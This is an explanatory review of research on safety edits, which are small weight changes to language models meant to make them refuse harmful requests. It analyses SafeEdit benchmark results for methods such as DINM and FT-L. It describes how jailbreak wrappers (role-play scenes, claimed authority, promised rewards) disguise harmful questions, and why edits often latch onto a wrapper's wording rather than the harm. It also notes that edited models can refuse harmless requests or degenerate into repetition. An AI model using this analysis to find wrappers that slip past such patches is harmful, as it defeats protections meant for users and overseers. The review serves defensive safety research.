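# How well safety edits to language models carry over to new harmful prompts, attack styles and languages

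## What a safety edit is and how its reach is measured

A safety edit is a small, permanent change to a language model's weights, meant to make the model refuse harmful requests in general. Researchers compute it from a few harmful prompts, sometimes only one. The technique grew out of knowledge editing, which researchers developed to correct individual facts in a model without retraining it. Safety edits are attractive because someone who finds a prompt that gets a released model to write something dangerous could patch the weights with far less data and computation than a new round of safety training would need.

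Nobody can list every harmful prompt a model will receive, so an edit is of little use if it works only on the prompts in its edit set (the prompts and target responses used to compute it). How far the effect extends beyond that set has to be tested. The experiments use open models, nearly all with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Interpreting the results requires knowing which part of the model an edit changes and how the tests vary the prompt.

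### Keys, values and the matrix between them

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. The layer adds the outputs of both parts to the vector it received and passes on the sum.

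Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed the interpretation of feed-forward blocks that much model editing relies on, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. According to the paper, these blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. In its simplest form, a block consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Geva and colleagues treated each row of the first matrix as a key, which detects a pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second as a value, which the block adds to its output in proportion to how strongly the key responds. To check this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower nine layers the patterns were mostly shallow, often a shared last word,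 while in the upper layers more of them concerned meaning, such as a shared topic of television shows.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave the idea the form that safety edits use. Here the key is the whole vector $k$ that reaches the last matrix of the block, and the value is the vector $v$ that this matrix returns for it:

$$v = Wk$$

(Attention has keys and values too, but they are a different thing under the same names.) Newer models compute $k$ in a more elaborate way. As Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, set it out, the block sends its input $x$ through two matrices in parallel, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to one of the results, and multiplies the two results element by element:

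$$k = \sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{up}\,x), \qquad v = W_{down}\,k$$

The last step is still one matrix times one vector, which makes a direct edit feasible. To change the block's output for a certain input, one can leave $k$ alone and alter the matrix so that multiplying it by $k$ gives a different $v$.

Meng and colleagues' example was a false fact, that the Space Needle is in Paris. They first ran a set of short texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model, recorded the key at the last token of the name and averaged the results into one key, $k_*$. Next they searched for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. Finally they solved for a new matrix that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible:

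$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. A little rearranging gives the effect of the edit on any other key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edited key has $s = 1$ and gets the full correction. A key with $s = 0.6$ gets 60% of it, and a key with $s = 0$ gets none. So the reach of such an edit at that layer depends on how much a new prompt's key overlaps with the edited key, with overlap defined by $C$.

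A safety edit stores a refusal as the value, where Meng and colleagues stored a fact such as "Paris". *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) computes the key from a harmful word, averaged over five sentences containing it, and optimises the value vector to make a refusal likely. It writes this link into the seventh and eighth layers of Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. *EVA* extends the same method, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues describe the operation as remapping harmful keys to safe values.

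The new matrix can also come from training instead of solving an equation. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) change the second matrix of one feed-forward block by a few steps of ordinary training, with one harmful prompt as the input and a safe response as the target. The expression for $s(k)$ does not hold as written for this type of edit. But every later prompt still passes through the changed matrix, and whether the change affects the response to a given prompt still depends on the keys that reach that matrix.

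### The harmful question and its wrapper

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and many models do refuse when asked directly. Users who want the answer anyway have learned to disguise the request. A disguised prompt consists of a harmful question, which is the plain request for harmful content, and a wrapper, which is the text around the question that gets the model to answer it, such as a role-play frame. Papers also call the wrapper an "attack prompt" or a "jailbreak template". Any number of questions can be used with the same wrapper, and vice versa.

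Suppose a model is edited using a single prompt, a harmful question inside a wrapper, and the edited model now refuses that prompt. The refusal could depend on the question, the wrapper, the combination of the two, or the fact that the request is harmful. Only the last would give the edit the reach its makers want, and testing the model on that prompt alone can't show which explanation is right.

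Systematic testing of this began with SafeEdit, the benchmark that Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in the same 2024 paper. Earlier datasets for making models less toxic contained harmful questions from a few categories and, as the team notes, overlooked the threat from wrappers. GPT-4 wrote SafeEdit's 540 questions, 60 for each of nine categories of harm, and the benchmark also has 48 wrappers. The team joined questions to wrappers and gave the combined prompts to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, to collect unsafe responses. They gave GPT-4 the questions alone to collect safe ones. After quality control, each instance had a prompt, a response to steer away from and a response to steer towards.

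Wang, Zhang and colleagues split the questions and the wrappers before combining them. They put 15 wrappers in each of the training, validation and test sets and held back the remaining three as out-of-domain wrappers. They split the questions 3:2:1, into 270, 180 and 90. Pairing each question with every wrapper in its set gives the published sizes of 4,050, 2,700 and 1,350 instances. All 1,350 test instances come from 90 questions and 15 wrappers, so the test set is large for some purposes but not for others.

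The wrappers are also less varied than the number 48 suggests. The benchmark classifies 38 of them as pretending, in which the prompt sets up a role or a fictional scene. Five invoke a special authority or mode (privilege escalation), three hide the request inside another task (attention shifting) and two appeal to emotion. If an edit uses a pretending wrapper and the tester draws a different wrapper at random from the whole pool, the replacement will also be a pretending wrapper about four times in five (37 chances in 47). With only two emotional wrappers, at least one of the three main sets must have none. A good score on "new wrappers" in SafeEdit is therefore mostly evidence that an edit carries over to new examples of a familiar style, and much weaker evidence that it carries over to a new style.

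Human graders could not read every response, so a trained classifier judges them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model often used to classify text, using 1,800 hand-labelled responses, and report an accuracy of about 97%. They treat an empty answer as neutral. At that accuracy, about 3% of the verdicts are wrong, so I would not rely much on a gap of two or three points between two methods.

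The later paper *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) uses the same data split and classifier. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measures but a different judge of safety.

### Defence success and the four generalization tests

Write $q$ for the question in the edit and $a$ for its wrapper, so that the edited prompt is $[q, a]$. Write $q'$ and $a'$ for a different question and a different wrapper, and $f_e$ for the model after the edit. Let $S$ equal 1 when the classifier judges a response safe and 0 when it does not. Each of SafeEdit's five safety measures is then an average of $S$, written $\mathbb{E}$, and the five differ only in the prompt that the edited model receives. (The benchmark also has separate measures of general performance, meaning how well the edited model still does ordinary tasks.)

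| Measure | Formula | Question | Wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence success | $\mathbb{E}\,S(f_e([q, a]))$ | same | same |
| Generalization: question alone | $\mathbb{E}\,S(f_e(q))$ | same | none |
| Generalization: other wrapper | $\mathbb{E}\,S(f_e([q, a']))$ | same | new |
| Generalization: other question | $\mathbb{E}\,S(f_e([q', a]))$ | new | same |
| Generalization: both changed | $\mathbb{E}\,S(f_e([q', a']))$ | new | new |

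Wang, Zhang and colleagues make each edit with one instance, test the edited model immediately, and average the results over all edits. A defence success of 90% therefore means that nine in ten edits worked on the prompt they were made for, not that a single edited model resisted 90% of the test set.

One of the benchmark's cases is a question about how to sell stolen art. Suppose the edit uses this question inside a wrapper that presents it as part of a villain's scene. If the edited model refuses the combined prompt, that counts towards defence success. The tester then tries four other prompts. The first is the stolen-art question alone. The second puts that question in a different wrapper, which promises the model a reward for answering. The third puts a different harmful question, such as how to forge a passport, in the villain's scene. The fourth combines the passport question with the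 promised reward, so it shares no wording with the edit except by accident.

The test results are more informative together than separately. A model that refuses the passport question in the villain's scene, but explains how to sell stolen art when offered a reward, has probably tied its refusal to the scene. The opposite pattern would suggest that the refusal is tied to the topic of stolen art. The test with both parts changed comes closest to measuring what an editor wants to know, but a failure does not show which change caused it. It is easy to read too much into the question-alone test, since it contains no new question and many models refuse plain questions even before editing.

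None of the five measures penalises a model that refuses every request, or one whose output has collapsed into repetition that the classifier counts as safe.

### Attack success rate and the need for a baseline

Other papers count failures instead of successes. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful response, so lower is safer. Wang, Weng and colleagues define it for a set $Q$ of harmful prompts as

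$$ASR(Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} I(f(q))$$

where $I$ equals 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. If one classifier sorted the same responses into safe and harmful with nothing in between, the attack success rate would simply be 1 minus the share of safe responses. In practice the numbers do not convert so neatly. Wang, Weng and colleagues use the classifier from HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests, and their attack prompts are not SafeEdit's. An attack success rate of 5% in their work and a defence success of 95% on SafeEdit are results of different tests.

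Either kind of score is hard to interpret without the unedited model's score on the same prompts. In a hypothetical test with 100 attack prompts, editing raises the number of safe responses from 84 to 88 for model A and from 10 to 60 for model B. Model A gained 4 safe responses out of a possible 16, and model B gained 50 out of a possible 90. B's result is more relevant to how well edits carry over, even though A is the safer model to use.

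Real models differ by this much. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' baselines, the unedited LLaMA2-7B-Chat already gave safe responses to 84.30% of the plain harmful questions. An edited version that scored 90% on the question-alone test would have gained less than six points. Wang, Weng and colleagues saw the same effect in attack success rates. One of their attacks, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, hardly worked on the unedited Llama-2-7B-chat, so the edit had little room to improve the result.

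The baseline has to come from the same test as well as the same model. A model that refuses most plain questions may answer many of them inside a wrapper, so subtracting its score on plain questions from the edited model's score on wrapped ones would understate the gain. Even with the right baseline, the difference is only a net figure. If an edit turns ten unsafe responses safe and four safe ones unsafe, the score rises by six and doesn't show the four reversals.

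### Shifts that the four tests omit

All four tests change the prompt in ways that the benchmark's makers chose in advance. SafeEdit's wrappers are fixed attacks, meaning that someone produced them before the edit, without access to the edited model, and then replayed them on it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries new wrappers on the edited model itself and keeps those that succeed. This is a harder test, because an edit can block an old wrapper without blocking others that a new search would find. Wang, Qiu and colleagues include adaptive attacks. They also test models that accept images, where the harmful request may be in the image while the text looks innocent.

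SafeEdit also evaluates only one response to one prompt at a time. In a real conversation, a user can spread a request over several turns, none of which looks alarming alone. The harmful part then appears in a context quite unlike the prompt used for the edit.

An edit's reach can also be measured across languages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues left images and languages other than English to future work. Dong and colleagues studied cross-lingual transfer, the effect in one language of an edit made in another. They note that earlier research on factual edits gave reason to doubt such transfer, because correcting a fact in one language does not necessarily change it in others, and that editing a model separately in every language would be infeasible at scale. SafeEdit's classifier was trained only on English, so they measured results with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multilingual Google model, and checked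 its classifications against human judgements.

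## One edited prompt tested on new questions and new wrappers

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, which introduced the SafeEdit benchmark, was the first paper to claim that a single edit can protect a model broadly. Its method, Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), edits a model with one harmful prompt and ten training steps. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the four generalization scores averaged 43.51% before the edit and 86.74% after it. On Mistral-7B-v0.1, DINM raised the average from 47.30% to 96.84%.

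The separate scores are more informative than the averages, especially for FT-L, a simpler edit the team ran for comparison. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, FT-L worked almost perfectly on new harmful questions as long as the wrapper stayed the same, but it lost much of its effect when the wrapper changed, even if the question was the one used in the edit.

### How DINM makes an edit

DINM starts from one SafeEdit instance, and its first step is to choose a layer. The method runs the model on the instance's prompt followed by the safe response, runs it again on the prompt followed by the unsafe response, and records the hidden states, meaning the vectors that each layer passes to the next. It then picks the layer $\ell$ where the two sets of hidden states are farthest apart:

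$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \lVert h_{\ell}^{safe} - h_{\ell}^{unsafe} \rVert$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues treat this as the toxic layer for that prompt. A different prompt can lead to a different layer.

Next, DINM freezes the whole model except the output matrix of the feed-forward block in the chosen layer, the matrix that turns keys into values. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat this matrix holds about 45 million of the model's 7 billion weights, well under 1%. Ten steps of ordinary training then adjust it to reduce a loss with two terms:

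$$\mathcal{L} = c\,\mathcal{L}_{edit} + \mathcal{L}_{keep}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{edit} = -\log P(y_{safe} \mid [x; s])$$

Here $x$ is the harmful prompt, $y_{safe}$ is the safe response, $s$ is a short safety instruction and $c$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term falls as the safe response becomes more likely. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour on an ordinary question moves away from that of the unedited model. SafeEdit supplies an ordinary request with each instance, such as writing an apology email to a customer whose order is late. This is a small sample of what the model should still do normally, and later researchers found that edited models often refused harmless requests or fell into repetition.

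After training, DINM still appends the instruction $s$ as a suffix to every query, so both the edited matrix and the instruction protect the model. If the unedited model doesn't get the same suffix, the measured difference between the two models includes the instruction's own effect as well as the edit's. The team's ablations, which remove one component at a time, give some evidence of how much each contributes.

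Like DINM, FT-L trains the feed-forward block of a single layer, but it chooses the layer by causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed to find the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact. MEND trains an auxiliary network to turn an example of the desired behaviour into a weight change. Ext-Sub uses two extra models, an "expert" and an "anti-expert", to isolate the harmful ability and remove it from the original model. MEND and Ext-Sub therefore need a good deal of data before they can edit anything, whereas DINM needs one instance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues still report higher average generalization for DINM than for any of the other three methods, on both models.

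### Results on LLaMA2 and Mistral

The table gives the percentage of safe responses from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with the gain over the unedited model in points.

| Prompt | Unedited | FT-L | FT-L gain | DINM | DINM gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited prompt | 44.44 | 97.70 | 53.26 | 96.02 | 51.58 |
| Question alone | 84.30 | 89.67 | 5.37 | 95.58 | 11.28 |
| Same question, new wrapper | 22.00 | 47.48 | 25.48 | 77.28 | 55.28 |
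| New question, same wrapper | 46.59 | 96.53 | 49.94 | 96.55 | 49.96 |
| Both new | 21.15 | 38.81 | 17.66 | 77.54 | 56.39 |

FT-L had a slightly higher defence success rate than DINM on the edited prompt itself. On a new question in the same wrapper, their gains differed by only 0.02 points. All of DINM's advantage comes from the other three tests, and most of it from the two with new wrappers.

*Adaptive Detoxification* contains the same LLaMA2 scores to two decimal places, so it is best not to count them as a second measurement. It also gives FT-L an average generalization of 74.04 on this model, but that is the mean of all five scores, including defence success. The four generalization scores alone average 68.12, which puts FT-L nearly 19 points behind DINM instead of 13.

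The last row shows DINM's hardest test on LLaMA2, in which neither the question nor the wrapper was used in the edit. Unsafe responses fell from about 79% of prompts to about 22%. This is a large drop for an edit made from one prompt, but many unsafe responses remain, and the rate could well be higher with wrappers in an unfamiliar style.

After editing with DINM, Mistral-7B-v0.1 averaged 96.84% over the four tests. No score can exceed 100%, so the lowest of the four was above 87%, which means DINM held up on this model when the wrapper changed. The unedited model's average of 47.30% probably includes many responses that were safe only because the output went off topic without answering, since Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model, trained to continue text and not to refuse requests. *Adaptive Detoxification* reports an average of only 20.63% on the same tests for the unedited Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2,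 which was trained to follow instructions.

### FT-L's dependence on the wrapper

Four of the five tests cover every combination of old or new question with old or new wrapper. Comparing their results gives an estimate of how much of FT-L's effect on LLaMA2 depended on the question and how much on the wrapper.

Changing the wrapper reduced FT-L's gain far more than changing the question did. With the edited question, a new wrapper reduced the gain from 53.26 points to 25.48. With a new question, it reduced the gain from 49.94 points to 17.66, making the average loss about 30 points. Changing the question reduced the gain by 3.32 points in the edited wrapper and 7.82 in a new one, an average of between 5 and 6.

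FT-L mostly taught LLaMA2-7B-Chat to refuse when a particular piece of surrounding text appears. If it had taught the model to recognise harm, the gain should have survived a change of wrapper, because the request is just as harmful in a new one. The new-question score of 96.53, which accounts for about half of FT-L's average gain over the four tests, is therefore not strong evidence of broad protection by itself.

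The raw scores would exaggerate this, because the edited model's score drops by about 50 points when only the wrapper changes (97.70 to 47.48). But the unedited model's score also drops by 22 points on the same change (44.44 to 22.00). If the replacement wrappers were a representative sample of the set the edited ones came from, those two baselines would be about equal. The replacements are evidently more effective against LLaMA2, and subtracting the baseline is necessary to separate this difference from the effect of the edit.

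Subtraction may not remove the problem completely, because a more effective wrapper could also be harder for any edit to defend against. FT-L's smaller gain would then partly reflect the replacement wrappers' difficulty rather than their unfamiliarity. DINM gained 55 points against the same replacements, so difficulty is less likely to be the main explanation. A cleaner check would be to make the edits with the replacement wrappers and test them on the original ones.

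FT-L still gains 17.66 points when both the question and the wrapper are new. This could be modest real transfer, but it could also come from phrases that different wrappers share or from general damage to the model's ability to answer. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

How much DINM's refusals depended on the wrapper varies partly with the measure used. In points, its gain was slightly larger with new wrappers (55.28 and 56.39) than with the edited one (51.58 and 49.96). But with new wrappers it removed a net 71% or so of the unsafe responses it could have removed, compared with 94% for new questions in the edited wrapper. Changing the question made almost no difference by either measure.

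### The same edits on newer models

Later work has re-examined these figures. The pattern that FT-L showed on LLaMA2, where the wrapper mattered far more than the question, did not recur on two newer models. *Adaptive Detoxification* tested FT-L and DINM on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with the same benchmark and classifier. FT-L's gains over the unedited models, in points, were:

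| Prompt | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited prompt | 53.26 | 67.36 | 73.17 |
| Question alone | 5.37 | 42.34 | −26.69 |
| Same question, new wrapper | 25.48 | 59.76 | 20.17 |
| New question, same wrapper | 49.94 | 65.95 | 10.31 |
| Both new | 17.66 | 62.38 | −7.31 |

On LLaMA3, FT-L's gain was roughly the same on every wrapped prompt, old or new. This may not mean that proper refusals transferred well, because the paper's example of FT-L's output on this model is a meaningless loop of characters, which the classifier can count as safe.

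On the instruction-trained Mistral, changing the wrapper removed most of FT-L's gain, and changing the question removed even more. Safe responses to plain harmful questions fell from 38.89% to 12.20%. Although defence success was above 80%, FT-L left the model no safer on average across the four generalization tests (19.75% after the edit, 20.63% before).

The LLaMA2 result shows that an edit can depend mainly on the wrapper, but not that FT-L edits usually do. The same procedure gave three different patterns on three models of similar size. All three models improved greatly on the edited prompt, so testing only that prompt would not have revealed these differences.

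DINM's average also changed, from 96.84% on Mistral-7B-v0.1 to 73.95% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, though these are different models, so this isn't a failed replication. On the Instruct model, its lowest score was 49.26%, for a new question in the edited wrapper, and it scored 81.85% when both the question and the wrapper were new. Dependence on the wrapper would produce the opposite pattern. Part of the reason may be that the original wrappers were harder for the unedited Instruct model than the replacements were.

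On LLaMA3, DINM's four generalization scores were all above 98%, while its defence success on the prompt used for the edit was only 82.89%. Carry-over from that prompt does not easily explain why the edit worked better on unseen prompts. Dong and colleagues raise this concern more generally, noting that the 2024 analysis did not consider degenerate output that passes as safe. They did find some support for the original claim. On Qwen2-7B, the model that held up best in their tests, a few DINM edits also improved safety on harmful prompts not yet used for editing.

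### Transfer between categories of harm

A "new" question can be on the same topic as the edited one. *Adaptive Detoxification* reprints a SafeEdit test instance in which the edited question and the new question for the same-wrapper test are both about adult films. The prompt with both parts changed uses a question about ethnic discrimination. If other instances follow this pattern, the scores near 96.5% for new questions in the same wrapper measure transfer to a neighbouring topic, which is easier than transfer to any kind of harm. The finding about FT-L and wrappers still holds, because that edit lost half its gain even when the question stayed the same.

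Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an edit made on one topic carries over to others. They made DINM edits with prompts from each of SafeEdit's nine categories and measured the share of safe responses in all nine, which gives 81 combinations. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the share was roughly 98% within the edited category and 75% outside it. On Mistral-7B-v0.1, it stayed above 95% throughout.

LLaMA2's edit partly carried over to other categories of harm. In those categories, 75% of responses were safe, compared with 21 to 47% for the unedited model on wrapped prompts in the main tests. This comparison assumes that the category test used wrapped prompts too. But unsafe responses were still about 12 times as common outside the edited category as within it (25% against 2%). Someone who patched a model after finding an attack about one kind of harm would therefore have much less reason to trust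 the patch on the other eight.

For Mistral, the category of the edited prompt hardly mattered. The edit may have made the model refuse in response to something all harmful requests share, or it may have made the model refuse nearly everything. Testing only harmful prompts can't show which explanation is right, however many categories they cover.

### What a shared layer would explain

The team's explanation for the transfer between categories is that most kinds of harm activate the same layer, so an edit made there for one kind should affect the others too. Both models have 32 layers. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, DINM selected layer 29 for 1,147 of the 1,350 test instances (85%). On Mistral-7B-v0.1, it selected the last layer, 32, for every instance.

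The two models fit this account, since Mistral had both complete agreement on a layer and better transfer. But this is only one comparison, and the models also differ in whether they had safety training. The 1,350 instances contain only 90 different questions.

A more basic problem is that the selection rule may favour late layers whatever the text is about. The distance between two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions. If both have length $r$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the distance is

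$$\lVert h^{safe} - h^{unsafe} \rVert = 2r\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

so doubling the lengths doubles the distance, even when the directions differ no more than before. And hidden vectors do get longer with depth. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia articles through seven models, including Llama-2-7B, and observed growing lengths on this perfectly ordinary text. Longer vectors can't be the whole story for LLaMA2, because steady growth would favour layer 32 and the usual choice was layer 29. For Mistral, where the choice was always the last layer, growth in length could account for a great deal. (Gupta and colleagues did not test a Mistral model.)

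It would help to run the same selection step on pairs of harmless responses to harmless questions. If it picks layer 29 again, the choice of that layer is not evidence about harm. If it picks a different layer, the original choice could still reflect the contrast between refusing and answering, because SafeEdit's safe responses are typically refusals and its unsafe responses are answers. That contrast is much the same for every category. A further control could test for this by comparing a polite refusal with a normal answer to the same innocent question.

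Even if layer 29 does play a special part in harmful responses, editing it might not transfer to other harmful prompts. The layer's output matrix in LLaMA2-7B-Chat takes keys with 11,008 components, so the keys for different harms could easily point in different directions, and an edit has little effect on keys that barely overlap with the edited ones. FT-L also changed a single layer that every prompt passes through, and much of its effect on LLaMA2 disappeared with a new wrapper.

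FT-L's results also cast doubt on whether DINM needed to edit the layer it selected. FT-L chose its layer by causal tracing, a method for locating facts, yet on LLaMA2 it almost exactly matched DINM's gain on new questions in the same wrapper. Unless causal tracing also happened to pick layer 29, DINM's "toxic" layer, that part of the transfer did not depend on finding it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues more generally that when researchers locate a behaviour in a model and edit it there, a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary for the change or the best place to make it. Showing either would require running DINM's training at other layers and comparing how well those edits transfer.

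Other experiments suggest that models begin to recognise harm in much earlier layers. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) removed layers from four language models and tested them on 100 harmful prompts. The layers whose removal weakened refusals were mainly early ones, and almost none of the later layers took part in the defence. Like the DINM team, the paper places toxic information in later layers, but in several rather than one.

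*Adaptive Detoxification* trained a simple linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the hidden state at the last token. Across three models, the classifier worked best between layers 10 and 15, where its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was close to 1. So the model has already computed information about whether a prompt is harmful by the time the prompt reaches layer 29.

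This allows another explanation of DINM's success, in which the late layer is just a convenient place to edit. The vectors arriving there contain information about the harm, the topic and the wrapper together. An edit that links refusal to the information about harm would work on new categories and new wrappers from any layer that receives that information. If the edit linked refusal to the wrapper instead, it would produce scores like FT-L's on LLaMA2.

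## Why an edit made on few prompts attaches to their wording

An edit made from one prompt only has to make the safe response more likely after that prompt, and several rules for refusing would achieve this. If the unedited model answers everything, they predict the following:

| Rule learned | Edited prompt | New question, edited wrapper | Edited question, new wrapper | Both new | Harmless question, edited wrapper |
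| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse this wrapper | refuses | refuses | answers | answers | refuses |
| Refuse this question | refuses | answers | refuses | answers | answers |
| Refuse harm | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | answers |
| Refuse everything | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The penalty term in DINM's loss discourages the last rule, but it uses an ordinary question with no wrapper, so a model that refuses everything in the edited wrapper incurs no penalty. A harmless question in that wrapper would reveal this problem, but SafeEdit's safety tests do not include one.

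Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, describe the same problem for factual edits and call it non-identifiability. An edit request specifies what the model should write after certain prompts but not after others, so infinitely many models satisfy it perfectly and behave differently on other prompts. The editor gets one of these models depending on inductive biases, which are properties of the original model and details of the procedure, such as which layer it may change and how large its steps are. The argument doesn't depend on the edited content being a fact, so it should also apply to safety edits.

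An edit may attach more to a prompt's wrapper than to the question inside it. An edit to a matrix affects later prompts more when their keys resemble the edited ones. Because a wrapper is often much longer than the question, two prompts with the same wrapper could have similar keys even if their questions have little in common. This is a conjecture, but DINM's ablations are consistent with it.

### How much the suffix contributed

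The suffix instruction that DINM adds to every query does not mention harm. It tells the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable, and then asks for the right response. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* includes ablations that separate the suffix from the weight change. These are the percentages of safe responses to new harmful questions:

| Version | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, edited wrapper | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, new wrapper | Mistral-7B-v0.1, edited wrapper | Mistral-7B-v0.1, new wrapper |
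| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 46.59 | 21.15 | 43.26 | 48.70 |
| Suffix alone | 63.41 | 55.33 | 62.22 | 74.81 |
| Edit alone | 98.91 | 52.17 | 95.40 | 60.60 |
| Edit and suffix | 96.55 | 77.54 | 99.56 | 93.59 |

In new wrappers, the suffix alone, which leaves the weights unchanged, gained 34 points on LLaMA2 and 26 on Mistral. The edit alone gained 31 and 12, and the full method gained 56 and 45. The edit's share of that gain depends on whether it is counted before or after the suffix. Counted before, it is 31 points on LLaMA2 and 12 on Mistral; counted after, it is 22 and 19.

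DINM's edit worked almost as well without the suffix when prompts used the same wrapper as the edit. But without the suffix, the edit depended on that wrapper much as FT-L's did on LLaMA2. When the wrapper changed, the edit's own gain fell from 52 points to 31 on LLaMA2, and from 52 to 12 on Mistral. The full method's scores hid this dependence because the suffix helped most in new wrappers, where the edit was weakest.

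The LLaMA2 scores for the edit alone probably come from a small sample. All five published scores match whole-number counts out of 92 (48/92 is 52.17%), while the full test set has 1,350 instances. With 92 prompts, the margin of error is about ten points, so the scores for the edit and the suffix in new wrappers are too close to tell apart on that model. The difference between 98.91% and 52.17% is much too large for sampling error to explain.

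This mild instruction may have such a large effect partly because of its position. Some SafeEdit wrappers end with the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue, and a suffix placed after those words interrupts the continuation. The suffix's content matters too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a suffix with an explicit instruction to refuse unsafe requests, and LLaMA2's score on the edited question in a new wrapper rose from 77.28 to 90.89.

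The edit may also have attached to the suffix. DINM trains with the suffix in place and every test prompt ends with it, so the rule "refuse when this suffix appears" would fit the edited prompt and look like excellent transfer. The penalty term should discourage this rule, since the ordinary question carries the suffix too. But when the team removed the penalty, the scores with both parts new changed by less than a point on either model. On Mistral, the edit and the suffix together gained 45 points, more than the 38 points their separate gains add up to. An edit partly tied to the suffix would produce this result, though percentage gains need not add up anyway.

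DINM's lead over rival edits depends on whether those edits also had the suffix. The team presents the suffix as part of DINM and does not say that FT-L, MEND or Ext-Sub received it. The scores suggest they didn't. With both parts new, all three scored below 47% on LLaMA2 and below 57% on Mistral, while the unedited models with the suffix alone scored 55.33% and 74.81%. If the rivals did have the suffix, each edit must have undone much of its benefit.

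If we compare only the weight changes, DINM's lead over the best rival shrinks from 31 points to 5 on LLaMA2 and from 37 to 4 on Mistral. This is still a respectable result, because DINM needs one example while those two rivals, Ext-Sub and MEND, use the whole training set. But the smaller lead is much weaker evidence that one example can teach a model to recognise harm.

### The layer, the padding and the example

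The ablations also give some of the missing evidence on whether DINM needs to edit the layer it selects. On LLaMA2, the choice of layer mattered mainly when the wrapper was new. Editing a randomly chosen layer did as well as the full method on the edited prompt (96.88%) and on new questions in the edited wrapper (96.52%). When both the question and the wrapper were new, it scored 60.07%, compared with 77.54% for the full method, and was only 5 points above the suffix alone.

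The Mistral results are harder to interpret. When both parts of the prompt were new, edits at layers 1, 15 and 31 scored 62.07%, 68.72% and 77.89%, compared with 93.59% at layer 32, which DINM selects. The edits at layers 1 and 15 did worse than the suffix without any edit. (The "random" layer in the main Mistral ablation is layer 1, the worst of the three.) But the edits at all three layers also did worse on the prompts used to make them, scoring 71 to 81% compared with 95% for layer 32, so ten training steps may have been too few at those layers. A fairer comparison would train each layer until it reached the same defence success.

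Padding has even less to do with harm, but it also affected how far the refusal carried over. Training code often adds filler tokens to the left or right of texts to make them the same length. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the filler on the right for LLaMA2. When they put it on the left, the scores for the edited prompt and for new questions in the edited wrapper changed by about a point at most, but the score for new questions in new wrappers fell from 77.54% to 62.15%. Tests that used only the edited wrapper would have missed this drop.

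The choice of example also matters. The team made three edits to LLaMA2, each from a different instance, and tested them on prompts that did not overlap with those instances. When both parts of the prompt were new, the edited models scored 79.01%, 83.21% and 87.16%, a mean of 83.13%, against 52.22% for the unedited model. On Mistral the three edits differed by only a point. Another table in the paper gives DINM's average over three experiments on this test set as 87.37%, which is higher than any of the three individual LLaMA2 scores, so this report uses the individual scores.

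Three examples are too few to estimate the full spread, and the main results do not show it because they average over 1,350 separate edits. A developer who patches a model after an incident makes one edit, based on the prompt that caused it, and cannot count on getting the average result.

### Whether the edit erases harmful content

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose another explanation for how widely DINM's effect carries over. They suggest that the edit partly erases toxic content from the weights, while conventional fine-tuning leaves the content there and bypasses it. If so, a new wrapper could elicit that content more easily from a fine-tuned model than from an edited one.

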